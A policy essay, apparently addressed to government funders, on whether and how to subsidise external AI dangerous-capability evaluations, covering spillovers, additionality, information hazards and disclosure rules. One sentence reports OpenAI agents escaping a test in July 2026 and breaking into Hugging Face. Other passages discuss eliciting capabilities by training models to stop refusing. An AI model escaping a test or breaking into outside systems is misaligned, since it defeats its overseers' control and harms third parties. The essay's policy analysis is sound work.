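*Sizing up Market Failures in Export Pioneering Activities* (Wei, Wei and Xu, 2017) is probably the most useful of these studies for an official, because it assumes that the spillover exists and examines whether it causes a market failure. A pioneer is "missing" when discovery costs more than any one potential exporter expects to earn from it, but less than all of them together expect to earn. This is much the same condition that makes a subsidy useful.

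The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how much firms differ. Suppose 100 identical firms each expect a profit of $200 from a new market, and discovering it costs $300. None will pay, although together they would gain $20,000. If their expected profits instead range from $0 to $600 with the same average, the best-placed firm will pay the $300 and there is no market failure. Hausmann and Rodrik's model assumes identical firms, as in the first case.

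Wei and colleagues estimated costs and profits from Chinese exports of 21 electronics products and then simulated markets of different sizes. The chance of a missing pioneer was 31% with five potential exporters, peaked at 71% with ten, and fell to 27% with 50 and 5% with 100. The chance that a firm would go too early from society's point of view never exceeded 2%. These figures depend heavily on the temporary sales advantage that pioneers had in the data. When the researchers removed that advantage from the simulation and changed nothing else, the peak rose above 95%.

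Nobody should apply these percentages to AI, but two differences suggest that the gap there is larger. The number of organisations able to run a serious test on an unreleased model is much closer to ten, where the simulated failure was most common, than to 100. The simulation also counts only the profits of potential exporters, whereas many beneficiaries of an AI finding, such as hospitals and banks, would never run an evaluation themselves. However, some evaluators have an unusually large stake of their own, which may narrow the gap. A government with networks to defend may test for cyber capabilities even if it ignores everybody else's benefit. A grant to a second team for the same search would then have to be justified as a check on the first.

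### How far publicly funded research spreads

Research grants offer better measurements, because a government that gives out money unevenly creates groups to compare. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. They matched the research topics the department announced to classes of patents, according to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes an earlier version of the paper. Some states add their own money to the federal grant and others don't, so Myers and Lanahan compared patenting across the two groups of states. This guards against the possibility that the department had picked technologies in which patenting was already common.

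By one estimate, for every patent that grant recipients produced, other people produced three more because of spillovers. Many of these were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted. An official who looked only at the recipients, or only at their immediate field, would therefore have missed most of the effect.

Patents vary enormously in value, and AI evaluations rarely produce any, so the estimate does not show that a discoverer keeps a quarter of the value. The estimate also concerns research that the state did fund, so it cannot show whether private funders would otherwise have paid for it. Forty percent of the spillovers went outside the United States. The foreign share could well be higher for a British evaluator of mostly American models, and a minister will have to decide whether benefits to foreigners count.

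### Who reuses an AI evaluation

Other organisations can reuse an evaluator's test on another model, or change what they do because of the evaluator's findings. Ordinary benchmarks are clearly reused. Esposito and Zhang describe a series of public language tests that became too easy for successive models, including SuperGLUE, on which models exceeded human performance within 18 months. They also cite documented cases of test questions appearing in the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Such leaks show how widely a public test can spread, but they also make its results less reliable. Governments rely on benchmarks too, as in the European Union's AI Act and the UK institute's evaluations, which Esposito and Zhang cite.

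There is less evidence of spillovers from dangerous capability tests. AISI ran its simulated network on models from two developers, but that is one evaluator reusing its own work. Developers cite outside evaluators such as Vals AI and Gray Swan when they release a model, but a developer that commissions a test and publishes the result has paid for the benefit it receives, so that benefit is not a spillover. A citation also shows only that somebody read the result. To establish a spillover, an evaluator would have to name an organisation that did not pay for the test, say what that organisation did differently because of the finding, and explain why it would not have found out anyway. Funders could ask grant holders to keep such a record, which would cost little and would soon be better evidence than any analogy with exporters.

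*The Benchmark Ceiling* is the most direct argument for treating evaluation as a public good, but it does not fill this gap. Only one of its nine sections presents original data, which cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. After controls for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the most difficult quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

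This is decent evidence that hard test questions require highly paid people, though Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that it does not identify the full social value of hard benchmarks. Like the shortfall in private investment, the finding that costs rise faster as AI models improve comes from an assumption in their model, and the pay data support it only indirectly.

The label "public good" also fits some evaluations better than others. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A published finding fits this definition well. But Esposito and Zhang themselves recommend protecting live test questions, and an evaluator that keeps its questions secret can charge developers to take the test. Each use also risks exposing the questions and making them less informative for the next user. A private test is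 therefore more like equipment that wears out, and its owner may be able to recover a fair part of the cost from fees. The case for public money is stronger for findings that the evaluator gives away.

### Whether private money would have paid

Additionality is the evaluation work that would not have happened without public money. An official could be right about every spillover above and still add no evaluation work if a donor or investor would otherwise have paid for the same search.

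Public money can displace private money. A donor who sees that the state has funded a project may give elsewhere, and an evaluator may use a grant for work it had already budgeted and move its own money to something else. A grant may also only move scarce researchers from one evaluator to another. Esposito and Zhang argue that such experts need years of professional practice to develop, so more money will not quickly produce more of them.

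If a state grant to METR displaced private donations, those donors might fund a less famous evaluator instead, but the state could support that evaluator more reliably by funding it directly. A general grant to METR or Vals, which have both just raised a lot of money, would probably add little testing in the short run. A grant of the same size might add a good deal if it paid for specific work that their existing supporters had declined to fund.

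That work is likely to be slow, repetitive or physical. One example is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, which tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work and had 153 participants. A cyber test like AISI's is expensive to build, but once it exists, running it on another model mostly takes computing power and some staff time. Researchers running a human trial have to recruit new people every time, because the previous participants have already learned from the tasks. They also need a laboratory, materials and supervisors throughout the trial.

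Even a trial with 153 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects. Suppose the participants are split equally between a group with AI and a group without, and half of those without AI complete a task. The trial would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level only if AI raised the success rate to about 72% or more. For a difficult task that only 5% complete unaided, a trial would need about 870 people to have the same chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. A trial with 153 people could therefore find "no significant difference" even if AI increased the risk by an amount that a government would care about very much.

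The models also change faster than anyone can run the trial. Recruitment, laboratory work and analysis take months, so a trial published in February 2026 could not have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Somebody would have to pay for another trial with a larger group and a newer model, and there is a good chance it would also produce a null result. Investors have little to gain from funding it, and donors who wanted the first trial may not want to keep funding repeats.

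But the trial is weak evidence that private money is lacking, since somebody did pay for it. Before citing it as a precedent for a grant, an official should find out its full cost and how much each funder contributed. If AI developers covered most of the cost, they could probably afford a repeat, and public money might only replace theirs. (The state might still want to pay to make the work independent, but that is a different justification.) If the money was a one-off gift from a single donor, a repeat is much less certain, and a grant is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen. If a government was already the main funder, the trial is very weak evidence of what private funders would do alone.

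### What to ask an applicant

One way to measure additionality after the fact is to compare firms that ranked just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it. Howell (2019) did this for the same Department of Energy programme, using its rankings of applicants from 1995 to 2013. Firms close to the cut-off should be much alike, so the grant is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. A funder of AI evaluations will have far too few applicants for good statistics, but it can still keep its rankings and ask unsuccessful applicants a year later whether they did the work anyway.

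Before making an award, the official has to rely mostly on the applicant, who has every reason to claim that nothing will happen without the grant. Documents written before the application are therefore worth more than assurances in it. These questions should help:

1. What will you do if we refuse? Ask for the budget and work plan that the board approved before the call for applications opened. If the project is already in them, it probably has a source of money.
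2. Whom else have you asked to pay for this project, and what did they say? A refusal from a donor who likes the evaluator but not the project is good evidence. An applicant who has asked nobody hasn't shown much.
3. How much money do you hold or expect that no donor has restricted to other work, and why is this project not worth spending it on?
4. Who will do the work, and what are they doing now? If the answer is a named researcher at another evaluator, the official should subtract whatever that evaluator will stop doing.
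5. Has the developer agreed to give you access, and would it pay for the test itself? If it would, the grant should buy something that the developer would not, such as a more thorough search.
6. Who else is running this search or already has the answer? A government can ask its own institute and security services about confidential work, which the applicant may not know about.
7. Which organisations will use the result without paying, and what will each of them decide differently? The official should telephone some of them, and ask whether they would contribute.
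8. What would you drop if we gave you half the money? The part that would go first is the part the second half of the grant really pays for, and it is often not the part that the application describes at most length.

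## Allowing for findings that are hazardous to publish

The argument for a subsidy has so far been based on the assumption that every reader of a finding benefits from it. A hospital that reads AISI's report on Mythos Preview can tighten its network, but a gang of extortionists can read the same report and learn which model is worth obtaining. The damage the gang does is also a spillover, because the evaluator doesn't bear it, just as the evaluator doesn't collect the hospital's gain. An official who counts only the gains will fund some searches that leave society worse off.

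Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the kinds he distinguished occur in AI evaluation. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a full record of a model's successful attack would be one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. He adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because an adversary must work out which of countless ways to do harm are worth trying, and publicity can point to a promising one.

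Attention hazards are a problem for evaluators because their job is to find the worst things a model can do. Bostrom notes that the better defenders are at focusing on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. A good evaluator will therefore tend to produce more hazardous findings than a poor one.

Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An evaluator who announces that a result is too dangerous to describe has also disclosed that the result exists. Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause, but left open how common or serious they are compared with its benefits. Officials can therefore use his terms to describe these harms,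 but his paper does not establish a presumption in favour of secrecy.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Much depends on what they call counterfactual possession, or whether each side would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication doesn't help either side if it already has the knowledge.

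A published finding also gives little to an attacker who can't use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not skilled enough to have done it themselves. A hostile intelligence service can probably do its own elicitation, and an unskilled amateur may not be able to follow the report. The greater concern is a criminal group with competent programmers but no research staff. There are many such groups in cybercrime. Presumably far fewer people have both the training and the wish to make a biological weapon, but any one of them could do much more damage.

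The balance also depends on whether defenders can use the knowledge, and how fast. When a researcher reports a software flaw, one company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines, so disclosure often favours defenders. Research on what makes a pathogen more dangerous doesn't come with a vaccine, and vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about publication from software security, where the balance is unusually favourable to openness.

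Findings about dangerous capabilities fall at both ends of this range, and one evaluator could easily produce both kinds in the same year. A developer can quickly restrict access to a model that people use over the internet, or block certain requests, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Network defenders can install updates within a week, while defences against a biological attack take far longer to build. A cyber finding about a closed model is therefore fairly close to a software flaw, and a biological finding about an open-weight model is closer to pathogen research.

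### The parts of a finding

An evaluator can give different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding, which is called graded disclosure. This is possible because different parts of a finding help different people.

| Part of the finding | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Developers, ministers and network owners learn that they need to act | A reason to try, and some assurance that trying will pay |
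| How severe it is | They can rank the threat against others and budget for it | Help in choosing a model and a target |
| How the evaluator tested for it | Other evaluators can check the result and repeat the test | A yardstick for improving their own system |
| How the evaluator elicited it | The developer can reproduce the behaviour and try to block it | Much of the work of misuse, already done |
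| How to defend against it | Anyone exposed can protect themselves | A hint about the weakness of anyone who hasn't followed the advice |

Defenders usually gain most from simply knowing that a capability exists. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, lists sharing such knowledge as an area of mutual interest. A company or country that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want even its competitors to know, so that they can deal with the risk. This describes what rivals ought to find in their interest, without evidence that they act accordingly, but it is still a reasonable starting point.

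Test methods are more hazardous to publish than they seem. An evaluator can use a simulated network that automatically scores attacks to measure how good a model is, but a criminal could use it to check whether the latest change to an attacking system had improved it. AISI described its network in general terms, including the number of steps and the absence of defenders, which gives readers enough detail to judge the result but not to rebuild the test.

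Elicitation details need the most care, but AISI's report shows that nobody can withhold all of them. The institute left out the model's commands but reported that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. This elicitation detail gives attackers a reason to use more tokens, but without it defenders would have mistaken the published score for the model's limit. AISI was probably right to include it, since any competent attacker would try a larger token budget anyway.

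Defensive advice is mostly safe to publish, but it carries some risk. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) points out that attackers can use flaws for which a patch exists against organisations that haven't installed it. Advice precise enough to be useful also tends to reveal the flaw.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple form of graded disclosure for audits of AI companies. Outsiders would get a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. This would protect both the company's secrets and the public, but the two aims can conflict. A rival developer would count as an outsider, even though its own model may have the same capability and it may need the details to check. Redaction also makes a finding less useful to everyone else, because readers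 who can't see how the evaluator got a result have to take it on trust.

### What publication does to the invented example

Suppose that publishing the £30m finding in the invented example would also cause £35m of harm, because attackers would use the details. With the same cost and the same odds, the search is then worth

0.2 × (£30m − £35m) − £2m = −£3m

Of that £3m expected loss to society, £2m is the cost of the search and £1m is expected net harm, so the search would be a bad idea even if the evaluator worked for nothing. But the evaluator's shortfall hasn't changed, so an official who looked only at that would still pay £1.4m, this time for a search expected to leave society worse off.

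Suppose instead that the evaluator gives the details only to the developer and to selected defenders, and publishes a summary. Some people who could have used the details never see them, so the benefit falls to £20m. The harm falls much further, to £2m, and the search is worth

0.2 × (£20m − £2m) − £2m = £1.6m

The evaluator, the test and the odds are the same in both cases, so whether the search deserves public money depends on the disclosure rule. An official needs to know that rule before deciding whether to fund the search.

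With these invented figures, a finding has to bring £10m more benefit than harm for the search to be worth its cost, because only one search in five produces a finding. Restricted release exceeds that threshold by £8m, which leaves some room for error. If a leak would have the same effect as full publication, the search is still worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below about 35%. Keeping a finding completely secret isn't a safe default either, because society has then spent £2m on the search and gained nothing.

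Restricted release may also require a larger subsidy. Evaluators earn much of their reputation from what they publish, so one that agrees to withhold the interesting part of a finding will probably gain less from it than the £3m in the example. A funder that offers every evaluator the same grant could then attract those that intend to publish in full and lose the more careful ones.

The invented figures make harm look easier to estimate than it is. Officials can ask defenders what they would do with a finding, but they can't ask attackers, and most of the expected harm may come from a small chance of something very bad. Officials can still ask which parts of a finding the harm depends on. If nearly all of it comes from the elicitation method, that method is worth withholding even when nobody can say whether the harm is £20m or £200m.

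### When the search itself adds danger

A search can do harm before anyone publishes a word, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. If B and H are the benefit and harm of releasing a finding, and h is the expected harm from the search itself, the search is worth

q(B − H) − C − h

The chance of a finding, q, doesn't reduce h, because an accident can happen even in a search that finds nothing. In the invented example with restricted release, h can be at most £1.6m, and a 1% chance of an accident costing £160m would reach that limit.

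The size of h depends partly on whether the evaluator is measuring what a model can already do or training it to do more. Measurement adds relatively little danger. The evaluator may give the model tools, more computing power or many attempts, but these don't change what the model has learned, and an attacker with the same access could do the same. The main risks are accidents, which better isolation can reduce, and theft of the records.

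Training differs from testing because an evaluator who trains a model on examples of attacks, and rewards it for succeeding, may end up with a system more dangerous than anything the model's developer had made. Somebody then has to guard that system. Song and colleagues make a similar distinction, warning that techniques that go beyond testing and bring out more dangerous abilities may be sensitive information.

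Some work lies between these two. An evaluator may train a model only to stop it refusing, which reveals abilities it already had. Attackers can do the same with an open-weight model, so a test that leaves this step out will understate the danger. With a closed model, an attacker would normally first have to steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The official can ask the applicant whether attackers could do the same thing with the access they are likely to have. If so, the evaluator is measuring a danger that exists. Otherwise the evaluator is making something new, and the official should ask who will hold it and when they will delete it.

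Evaluators have a respectable reason to go further, since training today's model towards next year's abilities could give defenders earlier warning. Bostrom's discussion of military research suggests the main objection. A country that is already far ahead may harm itself by inventing the next weapon early, because the invention eventually leaks and brings everyone to a more dangerous stage sooner. An evaluator who gives a model next year's attack abilities runs the same risk on a smaller scale. The warning may sometimes be worth the risk, but an official should treat this work as a separate project with its own value of h, and shouldn't fund it through a grant for testing.

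### How soon somebody else would find it

Withholding a finding protects people only briefly if attackers are about to discover it themselves, and it leaves defenders uninformed. Withholding it may be much more valuable if attackers would take ten years to discover it. Computer security researchers have tried to measure how soon others find the same software flaws, because governments that find flaws have to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep them secret for spying.

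Two studies from 2017 reached very different answers. Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, obtained 14 years of data on just over 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private research group. All relied on flaws that had no public fix when the group found them. Other people had typically found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws within 90 days and 5.76% within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaw became public, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

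In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the records of four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties had reported it independently.

| Software | Period | Flaws in the sample | Share reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
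| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version of the paper had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. Soon after it came out, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person sending several reports. Removing such cases lowered the rates for the two browsers by about three percentage points and did not change the main conclusion.

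The estimates differ most over short periods, which matter most when deciding how long to hold a finding back. Herr and colleagues put the three-month rediscovery rate at 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, more than ten times RAND's figure. For both products, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. RAND's exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws they could use and may have looked in different places from people who report flaws to software companies. Herr and colleagues counted serious flaws reported by anybody, including many that an attacker couldn't easily exploit. In figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, people rediscovered 16.9% of the flaws in the most severe tier and 28.1% in the next, which suggests that the worst flaws are harder to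 find.

Both studies also miss the people an official would most like to know about. Attackers who find a flaw don't report it, and researchers have little reason to report one that is already public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy want to know how often other states find them in secret. Records can have gaps even when nobody is hiding a discovery. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had been there for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

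In the invented example, if the benefit stays at £30m, full publication makes the search worthwhile only if more than about 43% of the £35m of harm would have occurred anyway because attackers would have made the discovery without help. Every rediscovery rate in the two studies is lower, including the 40% that RAND found over the whole 14 years. If dangerous capabilities behaved like software flaws, rediscovery would not be common enough to justify full publication here.

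Dangerous AI capabilities may well be rediscovered sooner than software flaws. Several evaluators run similar tests on each new model, and millions of people use the popular ones. The same capability can also appear in a different company's model, as happened when GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network that Mythos Preview had been first to complete, whereas a software flaw does not reappear in a competitor's product merely because the industry is improving. But very few people can test an unreleased model, and a finding that took months of skilled elicitation may stay rare for a while. State institutes could measure how quickly findings are rediscovered by keeping dated records of their confidential ones and checking how long it takes for someone else to publish the same thing, much as RAND did with its private collection of software flaws.

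Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for low rediscovery rates. Flaws may be so hard to find that few people find any, or so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one. If they are numerous, fixing one protects people only modestly, because an attacker will find another. The same applies to elicitation. If a model has a thousand ways round its safeguards, telling the developer about one of them achieves little. The number of ways is the more useful finding, and it is also much safer to publish than any of the methods.

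### The virus-hunting precedent

The US government has funded a search of this kind and then stopped. In October 2021 USAID, then its foreign aid agency, announced DEEP VZN, a five-year programme of about $125m led by Washington State University. The researchers planned to work with up to 12 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to look for unknown viruses in wild animals and identify those most likely to threaten people.

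Supporters argued that a virus that jumps from an animal to a person can cost the world trillions, as Covid-19 had just shown. The country where it happens, they said, has too little money and too little reason of its own to look for such viruses. Early knowledge of dangerous viruses could help health workers watch for them in the right places and give vaccine developers a head start. The programme would also train local laboratory staff, which would be useful whatever they found.

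Some critics doubted the benefit. In *Nature* in 2018, the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued against earlier plans to catalogue animal viruses. They said that there were far too many viruses for a catalogue to predict the next pandemic, and that it would be better to spend the money on watching for outbreaks in people. Others feared accidents, since a researcher who handles an unknown virus may catch it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought success would be the worst outcome. He argued that publicly identifying the viruses most capable of causing a pandemic would give a list of potential weapons to everyone with the skill to make them.

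In the formula, doubts about prediction lower B, Esvelt's objection raises H, and the fear of accidents raises h. An official who did not accept Esvelt's view of the hazard could therefore still have turned the programme down, on the grounds that its benefit was too speculative to justify even a modest hazard.

USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, well before its five years were up. David Willman, who reported the closure in *The BMJ* that September, linked it to safety fears. Doubts about the programme's usefulness and hostility in Congress also favoured closure, so it is not clear evidence that the hazard argument prevailed.

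AI evaluation closely resembles virus research in several ways. In both cases the state pays people to find dangers nobody has yet confirmed, the findings help only if someone acts on them, and the result most useful to defenders may also be the most useful to attackers. Laboratory work to find out how dangerous a virus could be also raises some of the same worries as training a model to do more.

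AI evaluation is easier to defend than the search for new viruses, at least when the evaluator tests models that are public or soon will be. A virus in a remote bat colony may never reach a person, so researchers can leave it alone, but anyone who stumbles on a capability in a model that millions of people use can already use it. A developer can also change or withdraw a closed model, which is impossible with a virus. The published genetic sequence of a virus stays useful to an attacker indefinitely, whereas the news that a closed model can attack a network is of little use to someone without access to the model.

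Most of these differences disappear for open-weight models. A method for eliciting a biological capability from a model that anyone can download will keep working for as long as somebody has a copy, because the developer can't fix the copies. For such findings, DEEP VZN is a better guide than software security, and an official should need a very good reason to fund any work that the evaluator intends to publish in full.

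## Setting disclosure terms before paying

The disclosure rule belongs in the grant agreement, before anyone knows what the search will find, because whether a search is worth funding can depend on the rule. Once there is a finding, the evaluator can gain a reputation by publishing it, the developer has a product to protect, and ministers may prefer silence.

### Four rules

Under full publication, the evaluator releases the whole finding, including its methods, as soon as it is ready. Under coordinated disclosure with a deadline, the evaluator first tells those who can fix the problem, then publishes on a set date whether or not they have fixed it. A confidential report goes to a government, which decides who else should know. Classification restricts the finding to people with security clearance and makes it a crime to pass it on.

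| Rule | Evaluator's reward | Developer's incentive to fix | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Full credit, at once | Strong, but attackers get the details on the same day | Everything |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Most of the credit, some months late | Strong, because the date is fixed | The main finding and most of the details, after a delay |
| Confidential report to government | Little, apart from the chance of further government work | As strong as the pressure officials choose to apply | Nothing, unless the government publishes |
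| Classification | Almost none | Weak, unless the developer has cleared staff who can read the finding | Nothing, possibly for decades |

A confidential report suits a finding that nobody can fix quickly. The government can ask its security services what hostile groups already know, and privately warn the most exposed organisations. But the public can't tell whether officials put pressure on the developer. Governments also carry out cyberattacks themselves, so an agency may be tempted to keep a capability secret for its own use. Even a body that used to publish may stop, as CAISSI has.

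Classification gives the strongest protection to a method that would stay dangerous for decades, such as a way of getting usable weapons advice from an open-weight model. It works poorly when many people have to respond. Engineers without clearance can't fix the problem, hospitals can't prepare for it, and other evaluators may spend money rediscovering it. Officials also have little reason to declassify anything, since they get no credit for doing so and take the blame if it goes wrong.

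Graded disclosure lets an official combine these rules. For example, an evaluator who finds a cyber capability in a closed model might publish its existence and severity after a short deadline but keep the elicitation method confidential.

### What secrecy does to the subsidy

Suppose that in the invented example secrecy cuts the evaluator's private return from £3m to £1m. Its expected return falls from £0.6m to 0.2 × £1m = £0.2m. The smallest subsidy that covers its expected loss therefore rises from £1.4m to £2m − £0.2m = £1.8m, so restriction makes public money more necessary. The state now pays £9m per finding on average instead of £7m, but the benefit of a restricted finding still exceeds its harm by £18m, twice that cost.

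An official who still offers £1.4m but demands secrecy may attract only evaluators who plan a cheaper search or hope to evade the terms later.

A state institute could also restore some of an evaluator's lost reputation by publicly confirming that the evaluator had made an important finding, without describing it. If this raised the evaluator's private return to £2m, the necessary subsidy would fall to £1.6m. Paying compensation also has a precedent in the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows inventors to claim for losses caused by a government secrecy order on their patent application.

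### What software companies do when a deadline approaches

Economists have both modelled and measured the effect of disclosure on software companies. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, consider a public body that learns of a flaw and gives the vendor, the company that makes the software, a protected period before publication. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. In simplified form, it minimises

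C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

Here τ is the time the vendor takes to patch and T is the length of the protected period. C is the cost of the patch, which rises if the vendor hurries. L is the loss to users, and λ is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. Society would want the vendor to minimise C + L, but because λ is below 1, a vendor left alone patches too late. Publication increases users' losses from each further day without a patch, and the vendor bears part of that increase, so a shorter protected period can make it patch sooner.

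A deadline can work better than either secrecy or immediate publication, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a patch costs £9m divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a 90-day patch costs £100,000 and a 30-day patch costs £300,000. Until it is patched, the flaw costs users £10,000 a day while it is secret and £90,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears one ninth of the users' loss.

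| Disclosure | When the vendor patches | Cost of patch plus loss to users |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 90 | £1.0m |
| After 30 days | Day 30 | £0.6m |
| At once | Day 30 | £3.0m |

The deadline produces the patch as fast as immediate publication does, without giving attackers a month's head start. Arora, Telang and Xu reach a similar result in their general model. The best protected period pushes the vendor to move faster, and the patch sometimes comes out on the day of disclosure. They also find that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, which is a reason to be sceptical when a developer asks for an extension on grounds of quality.

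The main empirical study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010), used records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release an outstanding patch at any given moment. If that likelihood were constant over time, a vendor that would otherwise have taken 100 days on average would take a little over 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when the disclosure came from someone other than CERT/CC.

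This is good evidence that publicity speeds up patches, but not proof, because flaws that become public early may differ from others in ways that also lead to faster patches. The result did hold in a second dataset. The slower response to disclosures from other sources suggests that a respected coordinator adds pressure beyond publicity alone, and a state institute might be able to do the same for a small evaluator.

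Attackers also respond to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a sharp rise in attacks, followed by a gradual decline. This fits Ablon and Bogart's warning about organisations that are slow to install patches.

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after a report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Its *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws the team reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the deadline. Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline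 expires, but not the technical details.

AI developers probably bear little of the harm to outsiders, so the reasoning in Arora, Telang and Xu's model suggests a short deadline. But a dangerous capability usually stays in the AI system even after the developer restricts access to it, unlike a software flaw, which a patch removes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so in that case the deadline should depend on how long defenders need to prepare.

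### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A small evaluator that discovers a dangerous capability may not know whom to call. The capability may concern several developers, a health ministry and thousands of network owners, whereas a software flaw often has a single vendor. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a central coordinator for reports of capabilities useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Finders, such as developers or outside evaluators, would send evidence to the coordinator, which would decide which reports matter and pass them to defenders who can investigate further and respond. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

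The proposal's main purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible. A funder who also wants the public to learn about a finding would have to add a disclosure deadline.

Parts of such a system exist, but they aren't coordinated. When the paper came out, a US executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two months later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, but an evaluator's discovery that a model could do harm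 doesn't necessarily count as an incident.

METR has tried a private version of graded disclosure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public report after each developer had approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. The public report gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had, but developers could veto the disclosure of non-public facts.

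### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Without a public rule, a contract with the developer usually decides what an evaluator can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. They had to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with the contract terms, so they could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. OpenAI did promise that payment would never depend on the results.

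On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced new agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, calls them a pilot. All four would supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

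Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review, in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own tests of alignment, or whether models behave as their developer intends. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each team member. Transluce decides what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

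A separate clause forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. Those findings will go in the full, confidential report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and so to the developer's own overseers instead of a government. This is a serious restriction, because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

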